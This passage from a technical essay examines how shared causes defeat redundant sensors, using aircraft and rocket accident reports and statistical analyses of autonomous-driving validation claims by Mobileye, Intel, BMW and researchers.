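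The fault-injection software has 94 routines, but it processes the camera, lidar and radar data separately and applies at most one fault to each frame. Engineers who want to test a common cause have to schedule matching faults in each stream themselves.

### An object that both sensors miss

An attacker can create a common cause with a single object. In 2021, Cao and colleagues altered an object's shape until driving software that used both camera and lidar failed to detect it, which led to collisions, according to a summary by Tian and colleagues. The attack worked on both sensors because an object's shape affects both the camera image and the laser reflections. Other researchers have since altered camera and lidar data separately while keeping them consistent, and have tested fusion software against sets of realistic data corruptions.

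Such a demonstration doesn't show how many ordinary objects have the same effect, because the researchers searched for a shape that would work. But a fault limit must also hold for deliberately designed inputs, so the demonstration is a direct counterexample for a car that might face an attacker.

### Accidents in aircraft and a rocket

Aviation has used redundant sensors for decades, and investigators publish detailed reports when the sensors fail. The table gives the fault limits under which each design would have worked.

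| Flight | Fault limit | What exceeded it | What the channels did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lufthansa 1829 (2014) | One of three angle-of-attack sensors | Two froze during the climb | The two faulty sensors agreed |
| XL Airways Germany 888T (2008) | One of three angle-of-attack sensors | Water froze inside two | The two faulty sensors agreed |
| Air France 447 (2009) | One of three airspeed measurements | Ice crystals blocked the probes | They disagreed |
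| Ariane 5 flight 501 (1996) | One of two guidance units | Both had the same software error | They stopped supplying flight data |

### Lufthansa 1829: how a working sensor lost its influence

The angle of attack is the angle at which a wing meets the air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. An Airbus A321 measures it with three small vanes that turn in the airflow, and its flight-control computers push the nose down if the angle passes a limit.

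On 5 November 2014, the vanes of sensors 1 and 2 froze as flight 1829 climbed out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. The German accident investigator BFU's *Interim Report* (2015) gives their recorded values as a constant 4.2° and 4.6°. Those readings were normal for a climb, and for several minutes nothing happened. But the limit falls as the aeroplane gets faster relative to the speed of sound. Shortly before 08:04 it was down to 4.2°, and the angle the computers had calculated was 0.3° above it. The co-pilot noticed something odd about the speed display and switched off the autopilot, and the computers immediately pushed the nose down. The aeroplane was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute, and levelled off about 4,000 feet lower after the captain pulled the stick all the way back.

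The computers that control the elevators compared each reading with the average of all three and rejected any that was too far from it. As long as sensors 1 and 2 both passed this check, the computers used only those two in their calculations. Sensor 3, the only correct one, therefore had no effect on the result even while it still counted as healthy. The dive was already under way when the computers rejected sensor 3, 62 seconds after the co-pilot had switched off the autopilot.

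The check was also bound to reject the wrong sensor. Suppose the two frozen sensors both read a and the working one reads b. The average is (2a + b)/3, so each frozen sensor differs from it by |a − b|/3 and the working sensor by 2|a − b|/3. Because the working sensor is twice as far from the average, it crosses any threshold first. The median would also have matched the frozen sensors, since it equals a.

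The rejection then misled the people trying to solve the problem. The aeroplane's fault display listed sensor 3, and technicians on the ground suggested switching off the unit that processed its data. The crew tried this, but it changed nothing, and they switched the unit back on. The technicians did not suggest that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen until they had looked at the values from all three sensors. Almost an hour after the dive, the crew switched off unit 2. The flight-control computers then had only one unit left that they accepted, so they changed to a mode without this protection, and the pilots no longer had to hold the stick back.

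A test for readings that change too little might have caught the fault much earlier. The two readings stayed constant for about an hour and a half, through a turn, a dive and a long cruise, which is hard to explain if the vanes were moving freely. Such a test doesn't compare the channels, so it doesn't matter that the frozen values were close together.

The manufacturer later examined the sensors with BFU present and found no damage or contamination that would explain the blockage. Inspecting each sensor on the ground would presumably have found nothing wrong either.

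### XL Airways 888T: the same fault with the opposite effect

Six years earlier, two frozen sensors contributed to a fatal accident near Perpignan, France. Workers had rinsed an Airbus A320 before repainting it, and water got into two of its angle-of-attack sensors. The water froze three days later, shortly after the aeroplane reached about 32,000 feet on a check flight, according to Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the official report. Albright, who also draws on that report, writes that the sensors' vanes stopped within about two minutes of each other at almost identical values.

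The crew didn't know this. They descended to low altitude and flew a low-speed test, expecting the protection to keep the aeroplane from stalling. As an aeroplane slows in level flight, its angle of attack rises, but the frozen vanes couldn't move to measure the increase. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* explains that the blocked sensors had made the protection inoperative. The aeroplane stalled, the crew failed to recover, and all seven people on board died.

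If the A320's computers used the sensors the way the related A321's do, they calculated the angle from the two frozen vanes and left out the one that still moved. An error in either direction can be dangerous. The frozen angle was too high in the Lufthansa incident, so the protection acted when it shouldn't have, and too low at Perpignan, so the protection did nothing when the crew needed it.

A change meant to improve a sensor can also make all three copies fail together. An earlier directive required airlines to replace the flat plates on A320-family angle-of-attack sensors with conic ones. EASA (2012), the European aviation regulator, then reported that all the angle-of-attack sensors on an A330 with conic plates had become blocked during a climb, and that the plates might have contributed. That left no working sensor to compare with the faulty ones. A 2013 US rule required airlines to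 put flat plates back on the A320 family.

### Air France 447: a disagreement without a correct value

An airliner measures its speed from the pressure in forward-facing tubes called pitot probes. On the A330, the flight-control computers use the median of three speeds. If one speed differs too much from the others, the computers drop it and average the remaining two. If those two then differ too much, the computers reject both. They also check whether the median falls by more than 30 knots in one second, which can reveal a fault even if all three probes fail together.

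On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked probes on an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. ATC Network's *Initial accident investigation report on the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447* reports that the speed on the left-hand display fell sharply, from about 275 knots to 60. A few moments later, the speed on the standby instruments fell too. The autopilot and automatic thrust disengaged, and the computers switched to a mode without protection against excessive angles of attack, which is roughly what the designers intended when airspeed becomes unreliable.

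The crew also noticed. *A332, en-route, Atlantic Ocean, 2009* cites the voice recording, on which one pilot acknowledges the change of mode. But comparing the instruments could not give the crew the correct speed. Forty-four seconds after the autopilot disengaged, one system showed 216 knots and the standby instruments showed 121. The pilot flying had already begun making inappropriate control inputs. The aeroplane stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

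The airspeed fault on this flight was detected, but the fallback failed. Pilots can fly safely for a while without an airspeed reading by holding a known combination of nose angle and engine thrust, and blockages of this kind usually clear within a minute or two. However, the fallback depended on two surprised people carrying it out correctly at night.

Other measurements can sometimes identify a blocked probe, because the aeroplane's computers use the measured pressure to calculate several other quantities. In one worked example for an A330 in cruise, a blockage that cuts the indicated speed from 272 to 97 knots also turns a 30-knot headwind into an implausible apparent tailwind of 249 knots. However, links between measurements also mean that bad speed data can disable a warning based on a different sensor. The A330's stall warning depends on the angle of attack, which the computers treat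 as invalid if all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, and this switches the warning off.

### Ariane 5 flight 501: two identical guidance units

The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched on 4 June 1996, carried two guidance units with identical hardware and software. One was in use while the other ran as a backup. The European Space Agency (ESA, 1996) reported that both units failed about 36 seconds into the flight. The rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. Identical copies protect against random breakages, but this failure came from a mistake that both units shared.

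BTW Media traces the failure to a function that Ariane 5 had inherited from Ariane 4 and didn't need after lift-off. It converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large, and the software had no protection against this. Each unit then shut down, as its specification required. The backup shut down about one data cycle before the main unit, so there was nothing to switch to when the main unit failed. The main unit then sent diagnostic data, which the flight computer treated as measurements and used to steer.

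Before that moment, comparing the two units would have revealed nothing wrong, because they ran the same program on nearly the same inputs. Unlike the frozen vanes, both units were still measuring the rocket's motion properly when they shut down. The common cause made them treat an error in an irrelevant calculation as fatal. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* therefore says that no sensor should be allowed to stop sending its best available data.

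That advice suits a rocket, which can't stop safely in flight, but the choice is less clear for a car. If a channel stops sending data when it detects a possible fault, the rest of the system can at least detect the loss and brake. If the channel keeps sending its best estimate, the estimate may be good, as it would have been on Ariane, or it may happen to agree with the output of another faulty channel. Either policy needs a fallback for the case in which both channels stop, though under the usual argument for redundancy that case is too unlikely to plan for.

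The board also recommended complete tests with as much real equipment as possible. The earlier tests had simulated the guidance units' outputs instead of using the real units, so they couldn't have triggered the error. Testing a car's fusion software on artificial obstacle lists has the same weakness, because it leaves out the sensors and networks whose shared errors matter most.

### Why accident reports can't supply a failure rate

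After the Lufthansa incident, BFU wanted to know how likely a repeat was. It received analyses of how often individual sensors had given suspiciously constant readings in airlines' flight recordings. Because the methods and circumstances differed and BFU didn't fully know them, its interim report left the probability for further investigation. Figures for individual sensors also wouldn't have shown how often two freeze on the same flight.

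Counting accidents doesn't give that figure either. On flight 1829, both vanes had been frozen for several minutes before anyone noticed a problem. If the aeroplane had levelled off lower and slower, they might have thawed on the way down without causing an incident. There would then have been no accident report, so investigators see only the shared faults that caused harm. To estimate the rate, somebody would have to search the recordings of ordinary flights for pairs of frozen sensors.

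Regulators did not wait for an estimate of how often two angle-of-attack vanes freeze together, because it was enough to know that this can happen and what it leads to. Within five weeks of the incident, Airbus had told A320-family crews to switch off two of the three air-data units if the protection activated wrongly, and EASA had made the procedure compulsory. Switching off the units removes the agreement between the frozen sensors, so the computers disable the protection. A later US rule, summarised by the US Department of Transportation, required airlines to replace certain angle-of-attack sensors and to inspect others and test their heating.

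## Driving data: testing channels separately and estimating error without ground truth

Accident reports can't show how often two channels fail together. Test driving can, but measuring failure rates as low as car makers aim for takes an enormous amount of driving. Developers have two main shortcuts. They can test each channel separately and multiply the failure rates, or they can estimate each channel's error rate from how often it agrees with the others, without recording what was really on the road. Both methods rely on the channels failing independently, and they make the car look safer than it is if the channels share failures.

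### How much driving a direct test takes

*If You Can Drive in Jerusalem You Can Drive (Almost) Anywhere* (Shashua, 2018) sets a target of at most one dangerous perception failure per billion hours for Mobileye, the Israeli driver-assistance company that Shashua heads. If the true rate were exactly one per billion hours, the probability of seeing no failures in a test of T hours would be e^(−T/1,000,000,000), which falls to 5% when T is 3 billion. A developer therefore needs about 3 billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident of meeting the target.

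Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) calculate in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that even one billion hours equals a year's driving for 3.3 million cars. A software update can also require restarting the test.

### Multiplying two failure rates

Mobileye's approach, which it calls true redundancy, uses one channel with only cameras and another with only radar and lidar. Each channel has to be able to drive the car alone, and Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes a separate test fleet for each.

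If each channel fails once in about 30,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Shashua therefore takes the square root of the target and puts the data needed at about 30,000 hours instead of a billion. He adds that the car doesn't have to drive itself while recording the data.

Mobileye has consistently given a figure of tens of thousands of hours for testing each channel separately, but the figure it compares this with has varied. It was a billion hours in 2018, "millions" in 2020, and hundreds of millions on its product page, *True Redundancy*. Each channel has to average 30,000 hours between failures, and demonstrating this takes more than 30,000 hours of testing. For 95% confidence in both channels together, each needs about 117,000 hours without a failure. This is still a tiny fraction of 3 billion hours, so the argument works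 if the failures are independent.

The square root depends on the unit of time. A billion hours is 3.6 trillion seconds, and the square root of that is 1.9 million seconds, or only 527 hours. If the unit is an hour, two failures count as joint when they happen in the same hour, even 40 minutes apart, but if it is a second, they must happen in the same second. For brief failures, the hour is the more cautious choice. However, independence is least plausible over a single second, when both channels are sensing the same scene.

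The requirement doesn't depend on the unit when it is stated as a fraction of camera failures. If the camera channel fails once in 31,600 hours, the other channel may fail at the same moment in at most one of every 31,600 camera failures.

Mobileye's explanations don't establish this. Its safety page reasons that separating the channels by sensor type makes them more independent, in the sense that the probability of missing an object is the product of the two channels' separate probabilities. But that product is guaranteed only if the channels are fully independent. In Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, Shashua compares the channels to an iPhone and an Android phone in the same pocket, whose chance of crashing together is "by all likelihood" the product of their separate chances. That is reasonable for software crashes, but a shared cause, such as falling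 into water, can disable both phones at once.

Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, makes the same argument for Intel, which had bought Mobileye. If two channels each fail once in 10,000 hours, a car that uses both is supposed to fail once in 100 million hours. Weast calculates that 100 test cars could demonstrate the 10,000-hour failure rate in a few months. This is about right, since 95% confidence requires about 300 hours of driving per car.

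Some of Weast's other calculations are wrong. Ten million hours at 30 mph is 300 million miles, not 30 billion, so direct testing would take a hundredth of the driving Weast suggests. A car that fails once in 100 million hours is also 2,000 times better, not 10,000 times better, than Weast's human driver, who has an injury crash every 50,000 hours.

Weast counts only failures that could affect safety, so missing an object 50 metres off the road doesn't count. This is sensible and lowers each channel's failure rate, but it doesn't make the remaining failures more independent.

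With two channels, multiplying error rates also helps with only one kind of error at a time. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle, it misses an obstacle only when both channels do, but it brakes for every "ghost" (an obstacle that isn't there) reported by either. If it brakes only when both channels report an obstacle, ghosts become rare but misses become common. Weast regards braking for ghosts as uncomfortable but harmless as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider it potentially dangerous at high speed with a car behind, and analyse a majority vote of three channels, which protects against both kinds of error.

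### A weaker condition than independence

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't assume full independence. They call two failures *one side c-approximate independent* if

P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails).

Independent failures meet this condition with c = 1, and a larger c allows some dependence. For a majority of three channels to miss a danger, both channels in at least one pair must miss it. There are three pairs, so if each channel misses with probability at most p, the vote misses with probability at most 3cp². The same limit applies to ghosts, so the total probability of both kinds of error is at most 6cp².

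If c = 1, a target of one in a billion allows each channel to fail on one example in 77,000. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore estimate that testing needs around 100,000 examples instead of a billion. This number grows only with the square root of c, so c = 100 would require ten times as many.

c can easily reach 100. It did in the earlier example, where both channels failed only in the hardest 1% of scenes and therefore failed together 100 times as often as independence predicts. If the channels always fail together, c is 1/p, or 77,000 in the current example, and the redundancy provides no benefit.

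The factor c also depends on how reliable the channels are. For two channels that each fail with probability p, and whose failures have correlation ρ, c is about 1 + ρ/p. With ρ = 0.01 and p = 1/77,000, c is about 770. If engineers reduce p to a tenth of that and ρ stays the same, c becomes about ten times larger. They therefore can't measure c on an early prototype and assume it holds for the finished car.

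Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue on physical grounds that c is small. Radar works in bad weather but can be misled by irrelevant metal objects, while cameras struggle in bad weather but aren't misled by metal. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect different errors from each, with the camera missing real objects and the lidar detecting objects that aren't there. They also expect these false detections in fog to make the car drive slowly, so that an unnecessary stop does little harm.

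The point about radar is good, but the point about lidar is weaker. Droplets can reflect laser light and produce ghosts, but they also weaken the returns from real objects. Tian and colleagues found that strong light can make both sensors miss things. The Apollo tests showed that lidar provides no backup for reading the colour of traffic lights. Ars Technica's *Intel's Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars* reports that one of Mobileye's camera-only test cars drove through a red light during a demonstration for television journalists.

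In the same article, Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that radar and lidar fail as independently as the argument requires, and wants someone to demonstrate that independence in practice. Sam Abuelsamid, an industry analyst, points out that the software that combines the channels can fail too. Redundant channels don't reduce this risk, so if the target for the whole car is one failure in a billion hours, the combining software alone must be at least that reliable.

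### What a correlation of 0.01 does to the saving

Gottschalk and colleagues worked out the data requirements for German roads, starting from one fatal accident caused by a human driver per 250 million km. In their best case, automated cars have to be ten times safer and perception is allowed half of the remaining risk, or one fatal accident per 5 billion km. Showing this directly with 95% confidence takes 15 billion km without a fatal accident. At one labelled image every 10 metres, that is 1.5 trillion images. Labelling them would cost about €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's GDP in 2019.

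If two channels fail independently, each can be allowed to fail once in about 71,000 km, the square root of 5 billion. Demonstrating that rate takes about 260,000 km per channel. If their failures have a correlation of 0.01, ρp dominates the earlier formula ρp + p², and each channel can be allowed to fail only once in about 50 million km.

| What the test has to show | Labelled images | Reduction |
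|---|---|---|
| The whole system is safe enough | 1.5 trillion | none |
| Each of two independent channels is good enough | 52 million | 28,712-fold |
| The same, with a correlation of 0.01 | 36.9 billion | about 40-fold |

A correlation of 0.01 alone limits the reduction to 100-fold, and testing the two channels on separate data lowers it to about 40-fold. At €0.775 per image, labelling costs about €40 million for independent channels and €29 billion with this correlation. The neural networks in Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments had correlations well above 0.01.

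A developer could try to prove that the correlation is low enough, meaning about as small as each channel's failure rate. Gottschalk and colleagues use a standard formula for the uncertainty of a measured correlation and find that this takes about

2.7 / (tolerable failure rate of the whole system)

observations, even if the true correlation is zero. In their best case, that is 13.5 billion km, compared with 15 billion km for testing the whole system directly.

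Their formula relies on a normal approximation, which is rough for events this rare, but simple counting with Mobileye's figures gives the same conclusion. The second channel may fail in at most one in 31,600 camera-channel failures. To show that with 95% confidence, a developer would have to collect about 95,000 camera failures and find that the second channel was working every time. At one camera failure per 31,600 hours, this takes 3 billion hours, as long as the direct test.

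### How Mobileye could answer

Mobileye could reply that its driver-assistance systems have already recorded billions of miles, far more than a test fleet could collect. A billion miles at 30 mph is about 33 million hours, from which the company could learn a great deal about the camera channel if it can establish what was really on the road. But these recordings can show joint failures only if the cars also carried the second channel's sensors, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that few cars have lidar.

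After a software update, engineers can run the new version on old recordings instead of driving the distance again. If the test car carried both channels' sensors, they can use the same recordings to find joint failures as well as separate ones. But reusing recordings doesn't reduce the amount of data needed to rule out a very rare joint failure.

It would be better to assume independence only within similar conditions. If shared failures come from heavy rain and low sun, engineers can measure each channel's failure rate in heavy rain, multiply the two rates, and weight the product by how often it rains heavily. In the example where all failures fall in the hardest 1% of scenes, this gives the correct joint rate instead of one that is 100 times too low. Failure rates are also quicker to measure in those scenes because failures are more common there. But the calculation misses any shared cause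 that engineers haven't listed, such as a calibration error that affects both channels or an unusual object that neither recognises.

The company could also set a much lower target. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires an average time between failures at least as good as the human figure, and separately requires that unreasonable risks be eliminated. Shashua had described a billion hours as 1,000 times better than human drivers, which puts the human figure at about a million hours. Testing that directly takes 3 million hours without a failure, or 90 million miles at 30 mph. A large fleet could drive that far, so the company would not need to assume independence.

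### Error rates from agreement alone

Testing channels separately still requires labeled recordings or some other record of the truth. With three channels whose errors are independent, developers can work out each channel's error rate without such a record.

Suppose three channels each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is an obstacle in the lane, and channel i is wrong with probability eᵢ. Two channels agree if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the agreement rate is

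aᵢⱼ = (1 − eᵢ)(1 − eⱼ) + eᵢeⱼ.

Let cᵢⱼ be twice the agreement rate minus 1 (these quantities are different from the factor c above). The formula then simplifies to

cᵢⱼ = (1 − 2eᵢ)(1 − 2eⱼ).

Multiplying c₁₂ by c₁₃ and dividing by c₂₃ cancels the terms for channels 2 and 3. This leaves (1 − 2e₁)², so

1 − 2e₁ = √(c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃).

The positive root is correct as long as each channel is right more than half the time.

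For example, error rates of 5%, 10% and 20% produce agreement rates of 0.86, 0.77 and 0.74. The values of cᵢⱼ are then 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. The formula gives √0.81 = 0.9, so the developer recovers the first channel's error rate, e₁ = 5%, without knowing any of the right answers.

Suppose that all three channels fail together on 2% of inputs and behave as before on the rest. The first channel's true error rate rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.9%. But the channels agree whenever they fail together, so the agreement rates rise slightly, to 0.863, 0.775 and 0.745. The formula now gives 4.9%, so the estimated error rate falls slightly even though the true rate has risen.

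Counting disagreements explains why. When errors are rare, the formula reduces to approximately

e₁ ≈ (d₁₂ + d₁₃ − d₂₃) / 2,

where dᵢⱼ is how often channels i and j disagree. An error common to all three channels causes no disagreements, so it never enters the calculation. If all the errors were shared, the channels would always agree, and the estimated error rate would be zero.

Three agreement rates are just enough to determine three error rates, so they can't also be used to test whether the errors are independent. A fourth channel allows a limited test. If the errors are independent, c₁₂ × c₃₄ must equal c₁₃ × c₂₄, so a mismatch would reveal dependence. But the two products are also equal when all four channels have the same error rate and sometimes fail together, so the test would miss that kind of dependence.

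The method needs some adaptation for distances because two wrong distances may be far apart, whereas two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match. Developers can turn a distance into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the obstacle is closer than the braking point, but the resulting error rate doesn't show how large the errors are.

### Berk and colleagues on redundant sensors

*Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018) describes a statistical method for estimating sensors' error rates from their redundancy, without ground truth. The work, a collaboration between the Technical University of Munich and Audi, covers both missed objects and ghosts (detections of objects that aren't there).

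The *beta-binomial* distribution models the dependence between sensors. In this model, the probability of an error varies between situations, but within each situation the sensors err independently. This is close to Eckhardt and Lee's idea that some inputs are hard for every program. The model's parameters are the average error probability p and the correlation ρ. When errors are rare, ρ is approximately the probability that one sensor errs given that another has. A correlation of 0.01 therefore means that when the lidar makes a mistake, the radar makes one too about 1% of the time.

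The earlier paper *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) calculates how much test driving the model implies. To demonstrate the target rate of one dangerous error in 10 million hours, a single sensor needs 19.2 million hours of driving without an error. That is 1.92 times the target interval instead of the usual 3 times, because Berk and colleagues use Bayesian statistics with a prior that gives more weight to very low error rates. They also divide the hours by weather, for example 65% in sunshine and 5% in snow, to match the region where the cars will drive.

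The case study then considers three identical sensors with a majority vote and a new measurement every 0.05 seconds. Its formulas imply the following requirements for each sensor.

| Correlation between sensors | One error allowed per | Error-free test hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 hours | 39 |
| 0.01 | about 300,000 hours | about 570,000 |
| 1 | 10 million hours | 19.2 million |

The extreme result in the first row shows how much independence matters. Two sensors that each make an error once a day would hardly ever do so in the same twentieth of a second if their errors were independent. Berk and colleagues conclude that testing is feasible when the sensors' errors are only weakly dependent. The dependence has to be very weak, since even a correlation of 0.01 leaves more than half a million hours of testing.

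Berk and colleagues also account for persistent errors. The software reacts only after several consistent measurements, so they count runs of consecutive errors and don't assume that each measurement is independent.

The case study is synthetic, so it shows what different correlations would imply but not how correlated real sensors are. In 2018, Berk and colleagues listed the dependence between different sensor technologies among the open problems. This dependence is what a developer most needs to know, and the agreement formula shows why it is hard to estimate from redundancy alone.

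Even a perfectly estimated error rate is an average over many frames. Like the average accuracy and coverage figures discussed earlier, it does not bound the error in the frame the controller is about to act on, even if all the channels agree.

### Dependence in safety standards

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic faults, requires designers to analyse dependent failures when they split a safety requirement between redundant parts. They look for common causes and for faults that can spread from one part to another. This analysis suits shared power supplies and processors better than two working sensors that misjudge the same scene. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) object that the standard expects engineers to fix every error they identify, whereas a perception system will always make some. They point out that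 no amount of work will produce a detector that is certain to find every pedestrian within 50 metres.

ISO 21448, the separate standard for inadequate performance, does cover misjudged scenes. According to Werling and colleagues, it suggests breaking down the acceptable risk for the whole car into requirements for its parts, but is vague about how. They find ISO/PAS 8800, the newer guidance on artificial intelligence in cars, doesn't solve the problem either, because it assumes engineers have already derived those requirements.

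*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) examines an example in ISO 21448 that calculates how far an automatic emergency braking system must drive to show that it rarely brakes for no reason. The example uses a Poisson distribution, which assumes that one false alarm doesn't make another more likely. This independence between events over time is different from independence between two channels at the same moment, and either can fail without the other. For example, a camera and a lidar may share every error even if those errors occur at random times.

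Betschinske and colleagues also reviewed the published methods for reducing test driving and found that all had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. A draft technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, suggests that Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over, need about as much road testing as current driver-assistance systems. Betschinske and colleagues note that deriving the requirement for Level 3 cars in the same way as for driver assistance would give an infeasible amount of testing.

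BMW had to solve this problem for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Werling and colleagues describe the system's safety framework. In their introductory example, a car has three sensors and brakes if at least two detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor misses no pedestrians, another misses one and the third misses two. If their failures are independent, the probability that the vote misses a pedestrian is about 0.000011. Showing this by testing the vote directly would take about 100,000 encounters, a hundred times as many.

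Nearly all of that saving comes from assuming that the sensors miss pedestrians independently. If the misses of each pair of sensors had a correlation of just 0.01, the vote could miss a pedestrian as much as six times as often as it would if they were independent. The 1,000 encounters are too few to rule this out. Even if no two sensors missed the same pedestrian in any of them, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that joint misses happen in fewer than about three encounters in 1,000.

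Werling and colleagues assume independence only in this first illustration. Their full framework uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of which quantities influence which others, with a probability distribution for each. Rain, for instance, can shorten the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and also make the road slippery, so late detection and long braking distances tend to occur together. A model that treated them as unrelated could underestimate the risk. The network can also include a common cause that affects several sensors. Werling and colleagues advise keeping even a weak influence if it affects more than one redundant channel.

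To find these influences, they recommend test-track experiments that vary several conditions together. In an illustration with artificial data, 100 experiments that changed one condition at a time did not reveal that another vehicle's angle affected how far away a sensor could detect it. A set of 96 experiments covering every combination of four conditions did reveal this, because the effect depended partly on the car's speed. The same approach could show that two channels both perform badly in a particular combination of rain and speed, if the engineers included those conditions in the experiment.
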